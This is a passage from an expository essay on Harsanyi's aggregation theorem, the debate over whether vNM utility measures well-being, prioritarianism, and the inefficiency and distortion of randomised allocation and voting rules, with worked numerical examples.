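| (x/100)² | Strongly averse | 0.06 |

In every row, she finds 25 pounds as good as a coin toss for 100. Harsanyi in effect accepted only the first row, because he regarded aversion to risk as a by-product of the falling value of extra money. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, also deny that expected utility theory requires this view. They find that a person's attitude to risk depends on the falling value of extra money and, independently, on their attitude to "pure risk".

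This seems to make well-being unobservable, which is a large part of why economists use vNM utility instead. Dietrich responds by assuming that a person's attitude to intrinsic risk is constant. For example, if an even chance of well-being 1 or 2 is as good for Ann as a certain 1.4, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good for her as a certain 2.4. vNM utility must then be a linear or exponential function of well-being. Apart from the zero and the unit, the only unknown is the strength of the person's aversion to intrinsic risk, which Dietrich uses further assumptions to determine.

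The resulting measure uses the same evidence as vNM utility about which prospects are better for a person, so Harsanyi could no longer reply that only his scale has an observable basis. But the measure is accurate only if its assumptions hold, and they may not, because a person might well become more willing to take risks as life gets better.

Dietrich also reinterprets Harsanyi's theorem. A society that maximises expected total well-being is neutral about risk in well-being, even if every member is averse to it, in which case the society overrides their attitude. Dietrich instead proposes "risk-impartial utilitarianism", in which society adopts its members' average attitude to such risk.

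### Should caution affect what people get?

Someone could accept that vNM utility mixes well-being with caution and still want society to maximise the sum of people's vNM utilities. They would want this out of respect for people's own judgements about risk, not because the sum measures total well-being.

This comes at a price in impartiality. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state the relevant principle: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose that a pound does Ann and Bob equal good. Giving Ann 25 pounds and Bob 75 has a sum of 1.25, while the reverse has a sum of about 0.87 + 0.25 = 1.12, so the sum violates the principle. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that Harsanyi's premises are compatible with impartiality only if the same curve connects utility with well-being for everybody. To see why, let u be Ann's curve and v be Bob's. Impartiality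 requires that, for any two levels of well-being s and t,

u(s) + v(t) = u(t) + v(s), and therefore u(s) − v(s) = u(t) − v(t).

The gap between the curves is the same at every level, so the curves differ at most by a constant.

If we multiply Ann's utilities by √2 to protect her, the sum favours an equal split of 100 pounds, but not of any other amount. With this weight, an extra pound is worth more to Ann than to Bob until she has 50 pounds, and less after that. Ann therefore gets the first 50 pounds and Bob gets the rest, so if there are 150 pounds to divide, she gets 50 and he gets 100.

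This pattern has some merit, because it moves risk from Ann, who dislikes it, to Bob, who doesn't mind it. Suppose there will be either 50 or 150 pounds to share, with equal probability, and nobody yet knows which. Under a rule of equal shares, Ann and Bob each get 25 or 75 pounds. Under the weighted sum, Ann gets 50 pounds for certain, while Bob gets nothing or 100. Ann prefers the weighted sum, because her utility for 50 pounds is 0.71 and her expected utility from equal shares is 0.68. Bob is indifferent, since he expects 50 pounds either way.

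But suppose everyone has known from the start that there will be 150 pounds. Ann has no risk to avoid, yet maximizing the sum of utilities still gives her half as much as Bob, because in Harsanyi's framework the value of an outcome doesn't depend on how likely it was. A defender can say that the division follows from a general rule for good and bad times that both would have accepted in advance. This is persuasive if Ann does get the first 50 pounds in bad times. If bad times never come, she gets the smaller share without having had any chance to benefit from the rule's protection.

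### Does well-being have a scale of its own?

Harsanyi never accepted that there was a problem. In a 1977 exchange, which Greaves reproduces, he pointed out that Sen did not dispute that, given the axioms, a rational society would maximise a weighted sum of vNM utilities. Harsanyi wrote that doing so while refusing to call those utilities "welfare" would be a "cumbersome camouflage operation".

This doesn't answer Sen, who could agree about the policy and still deny that it aimed to maximize total well-being. Sen imagined a conversation in which one speaker asks what welfare numbers could mean if they aren't vNM utilities. The other replies that they reflect his own views, reached by introspection, about how well off people are and how large the gaps between them are.

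Greaves suggests that the two men may have disagreed about what gives a concept meaning. On one view, a quantity has meaning only if it can be measured, and choices between lotteries measure vNM utility. On the other, we can understand what it is for one gain in well-being to be larger than another even if no one can measure it. Greaves finds both views too extreme and proposes instead that, before decision theory, the word "well-being" did not refer to any one scale.

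In an analogy that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow from Greaves, we can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the height, twice the surface or twice the volume. If well-being is similar, Harsanyi used vNM utility to make a vague idea precise, and then showed that utilitarianism is true on that reading. He did not confuse vNM utility with some other quantity, and Greaves regards the objection that he did as a minor dispute about words.

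The philosopher John Broome had earlier proposed using lotteries to define amounts of well-being where none existed before. If a fair coin toss between A and C is as good for someone as B, then by definition B lies halfway between A and C in well-being. Broome compares this to a balance, on which a heavy item and a light one together weigh as much as two medium ones.

The proposal relies on what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, the claim that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another if and only if its expected well-being is at least as high. Broome admits that this looks implausible at first. It implies that a gamble with equal chances of doubling your well-being or reducing it to zero is just as good for you as keeping your current well-being.

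Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an indirect argument for risk neutrality in well-being. As we saw, Harsanyi's premises and impartiality together require the same curve for everyone, so a single attitude to risk in well-being is correct for all. Neutrality stands out as the candidate because it favours neither caution nor boldness. But the argument concerns what is good for people, not what they prefer, so anyone who infers utilities from actual choices will still find different curves for different people.

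Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several ways to make well-being precise without lotteries, each of which requires its own assumption.

- *Trading off time.* If two years with an illness are as good as one healthy year, a year of illness counts as half a healthy one. Health economists use this method. It assumes that well-being adds up over a lifetime, with no falling value for extra years.
- *Trading off people.* If sparing two people one harm is as good as sparing one person another, the second harm is twice as large. This assumes that the moral value of an outcome is the sum of people's well-being, which is what Harsanyi wanted to prove.
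- *Comparing changes.* If exchanging C for B is as good for Ann as exchanging B for A, then B lies halfway. This requires the fewest assumptions about well-being, but Ann's choices between outcomes do not reveal such comparisons.

These methods can disagree. Suppose Ann has the illness and would accept an operation with at most a 30% risk of immediate death to be cured. Her life with the illness then has a vNM utility of 0.7, on a scale where death is 0 and health is 1. The time method assigns it a value of 0.5.

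If "well-being" is indeterminate between these scales, Harsanyi was free to choose one, but others are free to choose a different one, on which his sum might not be utilitarian. Calling vNM utility "well-being" also does not settle the practical question of whether Ann should get 25 pounds because she is cautious.

In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he denies that their proposal has an adequate normative justification.

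Saying that one lottery has twice the FLAW of another means that society should find certain mixtures of lotteries equally good, whether or not utility measures well-being. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, d’Aspremont and Mongin (2008) give a general reason. They consider a moral observer who ranks lists of people's vNM utilities and whose ranking satisfies independence. The ranking must stay the same if we multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number and add a separate constant to each person's. For this observer, differences in vNM utility therefore measure how much each person's interests count in a choice between lotteries. We need a further argument to show that a group with twice the FLAW has lost twice as much well-being.

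### A utilitarian who ignores lotteries

Fleurbaey and Mongin try to supply that argument. They take up Sen's demand for an independent concept of utility and begin with a classical utilitarian who has never thought about risk. This person assigns each individual a level of well-being in every certain outcome, by whatever method, and ranks outcomes by the total. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that if this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises, which are the vNM axioms and unanimous indifference, the well-being levels must be vNM utilities.

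To see why, suppose our utilitarian thinks that a pound always does the same amount of good, whether Ann or Bob gets it, and so cares only about the total number of pounds. Suppose also that a fair coin decides which of them gets all 100 pounds.

1. Each result of the toss has a total of 100 pounds. By the vNM axioms, the toss is exactly as good as giving Ann 100 pounds for certain.
2. Ann finds the toss as good as a certain 25 pounds, and Bob finds it as good as a certain 50. By unanimous indifference, the toss is exactly as good as giving Ann 25 pounds and Bob 50.
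3. That makes a total of 75 pounds equally good as a total of 100, which this utilitarian denies.

If the utilitarian uses Ann's and Bob's vNM utilities instead, the contradiction disappears, because the toss and the certain payments both give a total utility of 1.

The general proof has the same basis. Let s and t be Ann's and Bob's well-being. The utilitarian's value for an outcome is some increasing function of s + t, which we can call f. By Harsanyi's theorem it is also a weighted sum of their vNM utilities. If g(s) and h(t) are these utilities with the weights included, and we leave out the constant,

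f(s + t) = g(s) + h(t).

If a little well-being moves from Ann to Bob, the left side stays the same, so Ann's loss on the right must equal Bob's gain, however well off each was to begin with. This is possible only if g and h are straight lines with the same slope. Fleurbaey and Mongin require the functions to be continuous and people's levels of well-being to vary independently enough.

They then show that anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the utilitarian's well-being levels, possibly with unequal weights. They prefer this argument to a more direct one, which assumes that gambles reveal the size of gains in well-being, because Sen had questioned that assumption.

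Their result is conditional, and a utilitarian can avoid it by refusing to extend the ranking to lotteries in this way. Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian who would call Harsanyi's conditions irrelevant, but they accept that one might reject them as mistaken. In the example, a utilitarian could reject the second step because the toss always delivers 100 pounds' worth of well-being, while the certain payments deliver only 75. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being therefore has a reason to prefer the toss, even though Ann and Bob are both indifferent. The theorem establishes that nobody can combine utilitarianism, Harsanyi's premises and a measure of well-being that departs from people's attitudes to risk.

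### Prioritarianism

If vNM utility rises more slowly as well-being increases, a sum of utilities looks like a different moral theory, *prioritarianism*, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Prioritarianism, named by the philosopher Derek Parfit, ranks outcomes by adding up g(w) for each person, where w is the person's well-being and g is a concave function that rises but becomes flatter.

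Suppose g is the square root function. If Ann has 1 unit of well-being and Bob has 9, the sum of the square roots is 1 + 3 = 4. If both have 4 units, it is 2 + 2 = 4. The prioritarian therefore finds the two outcomes equally good, although the first contains 10 units of well-being and the second only 8. The prioritarian does not value equality in itself. In the first outcome, a benefit to Ann matters more than an equal benefit to Bob because her level is lower, but it would matter just as much if Bob did not exist.

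Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that Harsanyi's theorem connects attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. The theorem leads to utilitarianism if the right attitude to risk in well-being is neutral, and to prioritarianism if it is averse and the same for everyone. Dietrich likewise finds that the theorem supports prioritarianism once we replace vNM utility with the new measure of welfare.

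Most prioritarians do not want their view to depend on how people feel about risk. They want to give priority to the worse off even if each person's good under risk is their expected well-being. By Harsanyi's theorem, they must then give up one of its assumptions, and which one depends on whether they apply g before or after the risk is resolved.

Suppose first that they apply it afterwards. A fair coin toss gives Ann and Bob either 9 units each or nothing, and the alternative is 4 units each for certain. The toss has an expected value of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3 and the certain option has a value of 4, so society chooses the certain option. But the toss is better for both people, since each expects 4.5 units from it. Society's choice therefore violates the ex ante Pareto principle. Fleurbaey objects in *Assessing risky social situations* (2010) that such a society is more cautious than its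 own members even when no inequality is at stake, as here, where Ann and Bob always end up equal. Adler and some other philosophers accept the violation and apply the Pareto principle only to final outcomes.

Now suppose that they apply g to each person's expected well-being, before the coin is tossed. The first toss then has a value of 2 × √4.5, or about 4.24, and society chooses it, as both people wish. A different toss, which gives either Ann or Bob 9 units and the other nothing, also has a value of 4.24. Society therefore chooses it over giving each of them 2.5 units for certain, which has a value of only 3.16. But whichever way the coin lands, the outcome has a value of 3, which is worse than 3.16, so the choice violates statewise dominance.

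Prioritarians can keep all of Harsanyi's premises only by also giving priority to low levels of well-being within each person's own good, a strategy that Fleurbaey credits to Broome and to the economist Peter Hammond. They would have to hold that 4 units for certain is better for Ann than an even chance of 9 or nothing, because gains at low levels count for more in her own life as well. Ann is cautious and might agree. But if Bob cares only about his expected well-being, prioritarians would have to say that he is wrong about what is good for him.

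## How inefficient are randomised allocation and voting?

Even if vNM utilities do not measure well-being, they can show how much a group loses by using one procedure instead of another. Gonczarowski and Segev apply FLAW to the allocation of objects without money. Officials often allocate flats or school places by lot, and the recipients have no common unit for comparing their gains.

### Choosing in random order

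Random serial dictatorship puts people in a random order and lets each in turn take their favourite of the objects that remain. Governments and colleges assign housing this way, and other organisations use it for internships and school places. Nobody gains by lying about their preferences, because a person's stated ranking matters only when their turn comes, and a truthful ranking then gets them the best object left.

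The final allocation is always efficient. The first person has their favourite object, so taking it away would hurt them. The second has their favourite of the rest, and so on, so no exchange can help one person without hurting another.

The lottery over these allocations can still be wasteful. Suppose Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan share out four desks. Ann and Bob like desk a best and b second, while Carol and Dan like b best and a second. Each person's favourite has utility 1 and their second choice has utility v, between 0 and 1. Desks c and d are almost worthless to everyone, so we can treat their utility as 0. The first two people to choose take a and b.

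| First two to choose | Probability | Result | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each pair | 2/3 | Both get their favourite | 2 |
| Ann and Bob | 1/6 | One gets a, the other b | 1 + v |
| Carol and Dan | 1/6 | One gets b, the other a | 1 + v |

Ann gets desk a in half of the cases where the first two people to choose come from different pairs, which has probability 1/3. She also gets it when she chooses first and Bob second, which has probability 1/12. Her total chance of a is therefore 5/12. She gets b when Bob chooses first and she chooses second, which also has probability 1/12. By symmetry, everyone has a 5/12 chance of their favourite desk and a 1/12 chance of their second choice.

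They could all do better by tossing one coin between Ann and Bob for desk a and another between Carol and Dan for desk b. Everyone then gets their favourite with probability 1/2. Compared with random serial dictatorship, each person swaps a 1/12 chance of their second choice for a 1/12 chance of their favourite, and gains (1 − v)/12. This gain equals the FLAW of random serial dictatorship in this example, because everyone's utility runs from 0 to 1 over the Pareto frontier and no allocation has an average utility above 1/2. If v is 0.4, the FLAW is 0.05.

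The waste can't be seen once the order is known. If Ann has a and Bob has b, Carol would like Bob's desk but has nothing that he wants. But before the draw, Bob could give Dan his 1/12 chance of b in return for Dan's 1/12 chance of a, and both would gain. They can't make this trade afterwards, because no order gives b to Bob and a to Dan.

Zhou showed in 1990 that random serial dictatorship can be inefficient ex ante, and Manea showed in 2009 that it often is. Gonczarowski and Segev prove that every allocation random serial dictatorship produces would be on the Pareto frontier if people received it for certain. The Pareto inefficiency therefore comes entirely from randomising among these allocations.

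### How bad can it get?

The two coin tosses require only people's rankings, not their utilities. A procedure that uses only rankings, such as random serial dictatorship, is called an *ordinal mechanism*. Gonczarowski and Segev judge such a mechanism by its worst FLAW over all allocation problems. They prove that every ordinal mechanism has a FLAW of at least 1/2 − 1/n in some problem with n people, and that random serial dictatorship never has a FLAW above ln 2, or about 0.69.

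An example with four people shows where the lower bound comes from. Everyone ranks objects w, x, y and z in that order, but Ann cares only about getting w, Bob is happy with w or x, and Carol is happy with anything but z. Dan hardly minds which object he gets, but frontier scaling stretches his tiny, evenly spaced differences in utility to the full range from 0 to 1. The descriptions of Ann, Bob and Carol are approximate, since each of them slightly prefers the higher-ranked of any two objects.

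| | w | x | y | z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Carol | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Dan | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.5 |

Because the four rankings are identical, an ordinal mechanism that treats people alike has to give everyone an equal chance of each object, which makes the total expected utility 2. Giving w to Ann, x to Bob, y to Carol and z to Dan makes the total 3, so the average loss per person is (3 − 2)/4 = 1/4, which equals 1/2 − 1/4.

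A mechanism that favours some people by name also loses 1/4 on average across all the ways of assigning the four sets of utilities to the four names, so it must lose at least 1/4 under one of those assignments. With more people, the same construction brings the loss close to 1/2.

The proof of the upper bound has three steps and adapts work on ratios from *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matchings* (2014), by the computer scientists Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang.

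1. *Replace the frontier scale.* The worst FLAW is no higher than the worst average loss when each person's utility runs from 0 to 1 over all the objects. Random serial dictatorship never produces an inefficient allocation, so we can squeeze the utilities of objects below a person's frontier range into a tiny interval near 0 with almost no effect on the loss.
2. *Push utilities to the extremes.* Take a group of objects that one person values at intermediate levels, and raise or lower all these values together without changing the ranking. The lottery stays the same, and the shortfall from any fixed allocation changes at a constant rate. Moving the values in at least one direction therefore does not reduce the loss, so we need to consider only utilities close to 0 or 1.
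3. *Count the satisfied people.* Suppose that some allocation would give k of the n people an object they value at about 1. Each turn can spoil at most two of these k matches, by removing one person and by taking an object meant for another. After l turns, at least k − 2l of the n − l people still waiting can get a good object, so the next person gets one with probability at least (k − 2l)/(n − l).

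The bound is weakest when everyone could be satisfied at once. With 100 people, the chances in the third step are at least 100/100, 98/99, 96/98 and so on. They add up to about 31, so random serial dictatorship satisfies at least 31 people on average and loses at most about 0.69 per person.

Since 0.5 is about 72% of ln 2, no ordinal mechanism can have a worst-case FLAW more than about 28% below that of random serial dictatorship. Gonczarowski and Segev conclude that the procedure is approximately efficient, but this compares it only with other procedures that use the same limited information. Losing half of one's range is still a large loss, and the lower bound mainly shows how little information rankings contain. The 28% figure also compares each mechanism's own worst case, so another mechanism can do much better in a particular problem, as the coin tosses for desks a and b do.

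The same paper explains how to score an allocation that has already happened. This requires finding each person's worst object on the frontier. A computer can do this quickly, even though checking whether a given person could receive a given object in some efficient allocation is computationally intractable in general. To find Ann's worst object, the computer goes through her ranking from the bottom and stops at the first object for which everybody else could simultaneously have something they prefer to it.

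### People who dislike mixtures

These results assume that people satisfy the independence axiom. Dillenberger and Segal's *Allocation Mechanisms with Mixture-Averse Preferences* (2025) considers people who don't. If a mixture-averse person finds lotteries L and M equally good, they like a mixture of the two less than either.

Suppose Ann and Bob are both like this, and a mechanism gives each of them a half chance of L and a half chance of M. If Ann gets L and Bob gets M instead, both are better off, and nobody else has to lose anything because the total probability of each object is the same. Treating them identically is wasteful. Random serial dictatorship gives people with the same ranking the same lottery, often over many objects. Gonczarowski and Segev report that Dillenberger and Segal prove this mechanism is structurally far from every mechanism that is efficient ex ante. FLAW can't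 measure how much these people lose, because they have no vNM utilities.

### Differences and ratios

FLAW is a difference, but computer scientists usually report a ratio. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the *price of anarchy* in 1999, which compares the best possible result with the result in the worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. The 4/3 bound on driving times is one example. Another is Jin and Lu's 2023 proof that a first-price auction with independent bidders achieves at least 86% of the best expected value in equilibrium, and that this figure cannot be improved.

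As with the shared offices, a ratio of vNM utilities depends on where we put the zero. The table shows how much the ratio can change in the four-desk example if v is 0 and we add the same constant to everyone's utilities.

| Constant added | Best total | Total under random serial dictatorship | Ratio | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.2 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 6 | 5.67 | 1.06 | 0.083 |
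| −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 6 | 0.083 |

All three rows describe the same preferences and the same lottery. The ratio could be almost any number above 1, depending on the constant, while the average loss stays at 1/12.

Even when utility has a meaningful zero, a ratio is useful for judging how much of the possible value a procedure achieves, while a difference is useful for judging how much people lose. Suppose only one person in a group of 100 can get anything of value, worth 1 to them, and a procedure gives it to them with a probability of 10%. The best total is ten times the expected total, but the average loss is only 0.009 per person.

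### Voting with rankings alone

*Distortion* is the corresponding ratio for voting. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced it in 2006 to measure how much is lost when voters report rankings but not how strongly they feel. It is the highest ratio of the best candidate's total utility to the expected total utility of the candidate the voting rule chooses, over all rankings and all utilities that fit them.

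*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Half of the voters prefer a to b and half prefer b to a, so a rule that picks one winner may pick a. But a's supporters may be almost indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each candidate, while b's supporters have utility 1 for b and 0 for a. The average utility is then about 1/4 for a and 3/4 for b, so the ratio of the best candidate's average utility to the winner's is 3. A fair coin toss gives an expected average utility of 1/2, which lowers the ratio to 1.5.

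In this example each voter's utilities add up to 1. Much of the research makes this *unit-sum* assumption, which differs from giving everyone an equal range. With three candidates, a voter who likes only one has utilities (1, 0, 0), while a voter who likes two equally has (0.5, 0.5, 0) and so half the range. Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) note in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* that without one, no deterministic rule has a finite distortion, and the best randomised rule for a large electorate ignores the votes and picks a candidate at random.

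With unit-sum utilities, distortion depends on the number of candidates, m. The table shows how fast it grows, leaving out constant factors.

| Rule | Growth of distortion |
|---|---|
| Best deterministic rule | m² |
| Random dictatorship (a random voter's favourite wins) | m√m |
| A candidate picked at random | m |
| Best randomised rule | √m |

Plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most first places wins, achieves the m² rate. At least 1/m of the voters rank the winner first, and each of them has a utility of at least 1/m for that candidate. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m², and no candidate's average exceeds 1.

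No deterministic rule can do much better. Anshelevich and colleagues describe an election in which m − 2 candidates share the first places equally, and each of the other two is the second choice of half the voters. If one of the m − 2 wins, that candidate's few supporters may be indifferent among all m candidates, while a second choice is worth 1/2 to half the voters. If a second choice wins instead, the voters who ranked that candidate second may care only about their favourites. With 100 candidates, the ratio can reach about 2,450.

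Boutilier and colleagues proposed a randomised rule in 2015 that avoids such large losses. With probability 1/2, it picks a candidate uniformly at random. Otherwise, each candidate gets 1 point for every first place, 1/2 for every second place, 1/3 for every third place and so on, and wins with probability proportional to their points.

To see why, let w be the best candidate's average utility. A voter's utilities add up to 1, so the candidate in place r has a utility of at most 1/r, the number of points that place earns. The best candidate's average score is therefore at least w. Each voter gives out H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m points, so the points lottery picks the best candidate with probability at least w/H. The expected average utility under the whole rule is then at least w²/(2H) from the points lottery, and at least 1/(2m) from the random pick. The distortion is therefore at most 2H/w and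 at most 2mw. Whatever w is, the smaller of these bounds is at most 2√(mH), or about 46 for 100 candidates.

Randomising does not always help this much. Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues derive the m√m rate for random dictatorship in *Explainable and Efficient Randomized Voting Rules*, so in the worst case random dictatorship does worse than ignoring the votes. It can pick a candidate whom a few voters slightly prefer and everyone else dislikes.

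The results also depend on how voters turn utilities into rankings. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume that voters make random errors, more often between candidates they like almost equally. At one noise level, a voter ranks two candidates correctly 99% of the time if their utilities differ by 1, but only 62% of the time if they differ by 0.1. In a large electorate, the vote shares then reflect how strongly people feel. This matters for two deterministic rules, Borda, which gives more points for higher places, and Copeland, which elects whoever wins the most head-to-head contests. Their distortion has no finite bound without errors, but at this noise level it is at most about 5.1 however many candidates there are. The distortion of random dictatorship still grows in proportion to m.

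### Candidates at a distance

Another line of research treats voters and candidates as points in space, where distance might represent political disagreement. A voter's disutility from a candidate is the distance between them, and voters rank candidates from nearest to farthest. Distances have a common unit and a natural zero, so disutilities need no scaling. However, this approach makes the strong assumption that a given distance is equally bad for everyone.

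*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) explains the basic limits using two voters and two candidates, a and b, with the candidates one unit apart. Voter 1 prefers a and voter 2 prefers b. Two arrangements fit these rankings.

| Positions | Total cost of a | Total cost of b | Expected cost of a fair coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 at a, voter 2 halfway | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
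| Voter 1 halfway, voter 2 at b | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Whichever candidate a deterministic rule picks, the other could be three times better, so no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. A fair coin toss gives an expected ratio of 2 in both arrangements, and any other odds would give a higher ratio in one of them, so 2 is the lowest ratio a randomised rule could guarantee.

In 2020 Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found a deterministic rule that achieves a factor of 3. It elects a candidate c for whom we can pair each voter v with a partner u, using every voter once as a partner, so that v likes c at least as much as u's favourite. They proved that such a candidate always exists. Let o be the candidate with the smallest total distance to the voters. The distance from v to c is at most the distance from v to u's favourite, which is at most the distance from v to o, plus that from o to u,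 plus that from u to u's favourite. Since u's favourite is at least as close to u as o is, this sum is at most v's distance to o plus twice u's distance to o. When we add this up over all voters, the total distance to c is at most three times the total distance to o.

The best result for randomised rules took longer to find. Random dictatorship has a distortion of 3 − 2/n with n voters, which is close to 3 in a large election. Researchers conjectured that some rule would achieve 2, but two teams disproved this. A rule from 2024 reached 2.753 by mixing two lotteries. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) explains that the mixture does better than either lottery because the elections that are worst for one are best for the other. Others reached 2.5 and Shah reached 2.1441, with proofs obtained using the AI model GPT-5.6-Sol. Cai and colleagues have since reached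 2.1248.

*Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) summarises the current bounds and adds one for the simplest kind of lottery.

| Type of rule | Best guarantee so far | No rule can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 3 | 3 |
| Lottery over two candidates | Just under 3 | 2.33 |
| Any lottery | 2.1248 | 2.1126 |

Their general improvement on 3 is far too small to matter in practice. But if half the voters rank the same candidate first, a lottery between that candidate and another suitably chosen one guarantees 2.33.

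The information a randomised rule uses also limits how well it can do. According to *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026), a randomised rule that uses only the number of voters who prefer each candidate to each other candidate cannot guarantee a metric distortion below 3.

### When does chance improve welfare?

In Shah's example, the coin toss helps because we judge each rule by its worst case. If the two arrangements are equally likely, electing a has an expected cost of (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1, the same as the coin toss. The coin toss protects us from a bad arrangement of voters, but it doesn't lower the average cost.

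If we know how likely each set of utilities is, given the rankings, then electing the candidate with the highest expected total utility is always at least as good as any lottery. A lottery's expected total is a weighted average of the candidates' expected totals, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

*The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, 2023) studies voting when utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution. It shows that randomised rules then have no advantage over deterministic ones, and that with two candidates the majority's choice has the highest expected welfare. For example, suppose each utility is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A voter's expected utility is then 2/3 from their preferred candidate and 1/3 from the other. If 60 of 100 voters prefer *a* to *b*, the expected total utility is 53.3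 for *a* and 46.7 for *b*. Random dictatorship elects *a* with 60% probability, so its expected total is 50.7.

With two candidates, we can elect the majority's choice without knowing the distribution of utilities. For more candidates, the same paper proposes a deterministic rule, *binomial voting*. With three candidates, it gives 7 points for a first place, 4 for a second and 1 for a third. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and have a median of 0.5, the rule achieves at least a quarter of the best expected welfare, however the utilities are otherwise distributed.

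An average of ratios can make randomising look better than it is. Suppose the average utilities of the two evenly matched candidates from earlier are equally likely to be 1/4 and 3/4 or the reverse. If we divide the best utility by the utility achieved, electing candidate a gives 3 or 1, an average of 2, while a coin toss always gives 1.5. If we divide the utility achieved by the best utility, electing a gives 1/3 or 1, an average of 2/3, and a coin toss always gives 2/3. Expected utility is 1/2 either way, but the first ratio makes the coin toss look better. Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues use the second ratio, partly for this reason.

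The same reasoning applies to the desks. Giving a to Ann and b to Carol achieves a total utility of 2, the same as the two coin tosses. The coin tosses can still be useful because they are fair to Bob and Dan, but they don't raise the total. In voting, Ebadian and colleagues point out that randomising also makes it harder to gain by voting dishonestly and can protect minorities. They think it suits frequent, low-stakes decisions, and that people generally find it unpalatable in major elections.

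### What the average hides

Distortion considers only the expected total cost, so it ignores who bears the cost and how much the total varies. Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala (2017), in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules*, propose a *fairness ratio* that accounts for who bears it. For each number k, the sum of the k largest costs to individual voters under the chosen candidate is divided by the lowest such sum under any candidate. The fairness ratio is the highest result over all k and all distances that fit the rankings. The division compares the costs to the worst-off voters when k is 1, and total costs when k is the number of voters.

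Suppose one voter stands at a, another stands at b one unit away, and a third candidate, c, is halfway between them.

| | Individual costs | Total cost | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fair coin between a and b | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

All four options have the same total cost, but the largest cost to any voter is twice as high for a, b and the coin toss as for c. The coin toss does no better than a because Goel and colleagues calculate the largest cost for each outcome of the toss and then average them. Each voter's expected cost under the coin toss is 0.5, but somebody always ends up with a cost of 1.

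When costs are distances, a low total cost limits how unfair an outcome can be. *Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules* (Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy, 2018) proves that any chosen candidate's fairness ratio exceeds its distortion by at most 2. A deterministic rule with a distortion of 3 therefore has a fairness ratio of at most 5. Copeland also has a fairness ratio of at most 5, and random dictatorship has one of at most 3 in expectation.

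A randomised rule can have a good fairness ratio and still carry a small chance of a very bad result. The 2017 paper illustrates this with voters at two points one unit apart. Suppose 99 voters stand at a and one stands at b. The total distance from the voters to the winner is 1 if a is elected and 99 if b is elected. Random dictatorship elects b with a probability of 1%, so the expected total is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 99 = 1.98, less than twice the minimum. But if society cares about the square of the total, because it especially wants to avoid very large totals, the expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,801 = 99, compared with 1 for electing a. As the number of voters at a increases, the ratio of expected squares grows without limit, while the ratio of expected totals stays below 2.

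## Does averaging over outcomes leave any reason to toss a coin?

Suppose a hospital has one kidney to transplant and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) use this example in *Fairness and risk attitudes* and note that people commonly think the hospital should hold a fair draw. The table lists Ann's utility first, then Bob's, where 1 means the patient gets the kidney and 0 means the patient doesn't.

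| | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the kidney to Ann | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

A society that averages the total over the possible outcomes is indifferent between the two policies. FLAW is 0 for both, because no lottery gives the patients a higher average utility. Diamond (1967) objected in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* that the toss is better because it gives Bob a "fair shake". The ex ante Pareto principle doesn't rank the two policies, since Ann prefers the gift and Bob prefers the toss.

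Diamond's judgement fits much actual practice. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, mention lotteries for military service, kidney machines, school places and public housing. But people may hold a lottery for other reasons. In 1841 a seaman named Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck. The judge at his trial said the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly to put people with equal rights on an equal footing and partly to "guard against partiality and oppression". A society that averages can accept the second reason, because an official who is free to choose may pick a friend who would benefit less, and a compulsory draw among the neediest patients prevents this. Only the first reason applies in Diamond's case, because the total is the same whoever gets the kidney.

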